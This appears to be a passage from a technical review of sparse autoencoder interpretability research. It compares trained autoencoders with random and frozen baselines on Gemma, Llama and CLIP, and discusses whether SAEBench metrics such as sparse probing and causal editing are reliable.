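Commenters also pointed out that the control was not new. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its units responded to a single token. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does. The study's auto-interpretability scores separated the trained and random models well, consistent with the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models.

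One commenter gave another example of a unit that he said would not occur in a random transformer, one that responds to a token's position in the text. This is doubtful for models that add a separate vector for each position, because even random position vectors identify the position, just as random token vectors identify the word.

Evidence from chess also suggests that what autoencoders find depends on whether the model was trained. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If so, a random chess model has less sparse structure in its input to pass on, which would make trained and random models easier to tell apart in chess than in language.

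### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random. They worked with layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 units. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted ones:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder vectors that never change. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
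- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its vectors, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. It learns the decoder and the thresholds at which the units switch on.

The comparison included two tests from *SAEBench* in addition to reconstruction and auto-interpretability. Sparse probing selects the unit whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a given property, such as a profession, and trains a simple classifier on that unit. RAVEL, the causal-editing test, transfers unit activations from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit changes the model's output to place Paris in Japan but keeps French as the language spoken there.

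The table shows average results over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active units.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing with one unit | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

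The average auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its units scoring above 0.7.

The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders is too strong. It compares the fully trained version with the frozen decoder on probing but with the soft-frozen decoder on editing, and no single baseline comes closest on both at layer 12. Across all the models and autoencoders tested, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per version, the lack of a significant advantage in the remaining comparisons does not establish that the versions are equal.

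The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5 rather than 0. Each score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would get 0 for the first and close to 1 for the second. One frozen autoencoder on Llama explained none of the variance and could not classify anything, but it still scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table has only a quarter of the trained version's success. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained versions scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the gaps there are small mainly because the edits rarely worked for any version.

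### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder, the strongest baseline overall, is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a probability of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within reach of any of the decoder vectors. They infer that the vectors can make only "vanishingly small adjustments". But a vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can turn by 37 degrees. If the true feature is at right angles to the starting value, the vector can reach a similarity of

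$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong alignment. The calculation rules out a close match with the feature, not a partial one.

The encoder also learns freely in both decoder baselines. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when units are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, therefore calls sparse probing an encoder-only metric. High scores for a frozen decoder show that these two tests cannot evaluate the decoder vectors, not that the units are meaningless.

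The frozen encoder is a better test of whether learned activation patterns matter, and it does worse than the fully trained version on every measure in the table. It may still partly succeed because Gemma's training has already arranged its activations so that related texts are close together, and even a random projection can pick out a group of related texts. Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that, among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

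They also suggest that ordinary training relies heavily on the random starting values. After 5 per cent of training, one JumpReLU autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction. Reconstruction can therefore be good before the decoder has changed much, but the units may still improve later.

### Recovering known features

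Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so a frozen baseline cannot show which units are correct. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 units and set the number of active units to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

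When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did similarly badly. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was solvable. These results are the paper's clearest evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features.

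In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. The autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. These figures look less bad once frequency counts. The researchers drew the logarithm of each feature's frequency evenly from a range of 4.3 powers of ten. The most frequent 8 per cent of features therefore account for a share of

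$$1-10^{-0.08\times4.3}\approx0.55$$

of all activations, and the most frequent 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. The autoencoders recovered mostly the frequent features. What they missed was the long tail of rare ones, which would matter to someone who wants to find a rare but dangerous behaviour.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was specific to the artificial data.

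### The scores, the autoencoders and the language models

The two studies test different claims. A score that is high on a random language model cannot prove that the model learned the features, and one that is high for a partly random autoencoder cannot prove that the random part matches the model's features. Neither paper tested a frozen autoencoder on a random language model, which would show how much the frozen baselines' scores depend on what Gemma and Llama had learned.

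The scores are also less precise than many comparisons require. Chanin ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on the same autoencoder and calculated that two single runs of one-unit probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 in the table is smaller, although each figure averages three training seeds. He also tested 35 autoencoders on artificial data and found that probing scores rose with the true quality of the dictionary, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features. Probing scores are therefore informative, even if a partly random autoencoder can score fairly well.

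Two other *SAEBench* tests did worse. Both switch off selected units and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained. At its standard setting, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

The results give more reason to distrust an autoencoder's individual units than its whole dictionary. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of units recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from another seed. A unit can therefore have a good description and help with reconstruction without being one of the language model's basic parts.

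The evidence about the language models is more limited. Heap and colleagues found complex, describable units only in trained models, which suggests that training adds features beyond word identity. Korznikov and colleagues did not change the language model, so their results cannot show how much it had learned.

### Controls for probes, circuits and images

A commenter in the discussion of the dead salmon asked what would happen if a linear probe replaced the sparse autoencoder. A probe also needs a random model as a control. A biography that contains "patients" and "ward" is likely to be a nurse's, and a random model's activations still record which words occurred. A probe trained on those activations could therefore often identify the profession, much as Alain and Bengio's probes could classify digits from an untrained image network. Only accuracy above that of the random model's probe is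 evidence of what the language model learned.

A random network is a more complicated control for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the embeddings of transformers and left all other weights random. The models still learned algorithmic skills. A circuit traced through such a model could produce the behaviour even though training never changed the weights in its layers. Trained embeddings can select useful computations from random layers, much as trained biases did in the image networks of Williams and colleagues. A control for circuits should therefore randomise the embeddings too.

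Researchers often interpret units in image models by looking at the pictures that activate them. Korznikov and colleagues used this method to compare trained autoencoders with completely random ones at four layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. For rarely active units, they displayed images from several levels of activation, not just the strongest. At layers 3 and 9, some trained units showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but at layers 5 and 7 many were ambiguous. CLIP itself kept its trained weights, so the random units could still reflect what it had learned about images.
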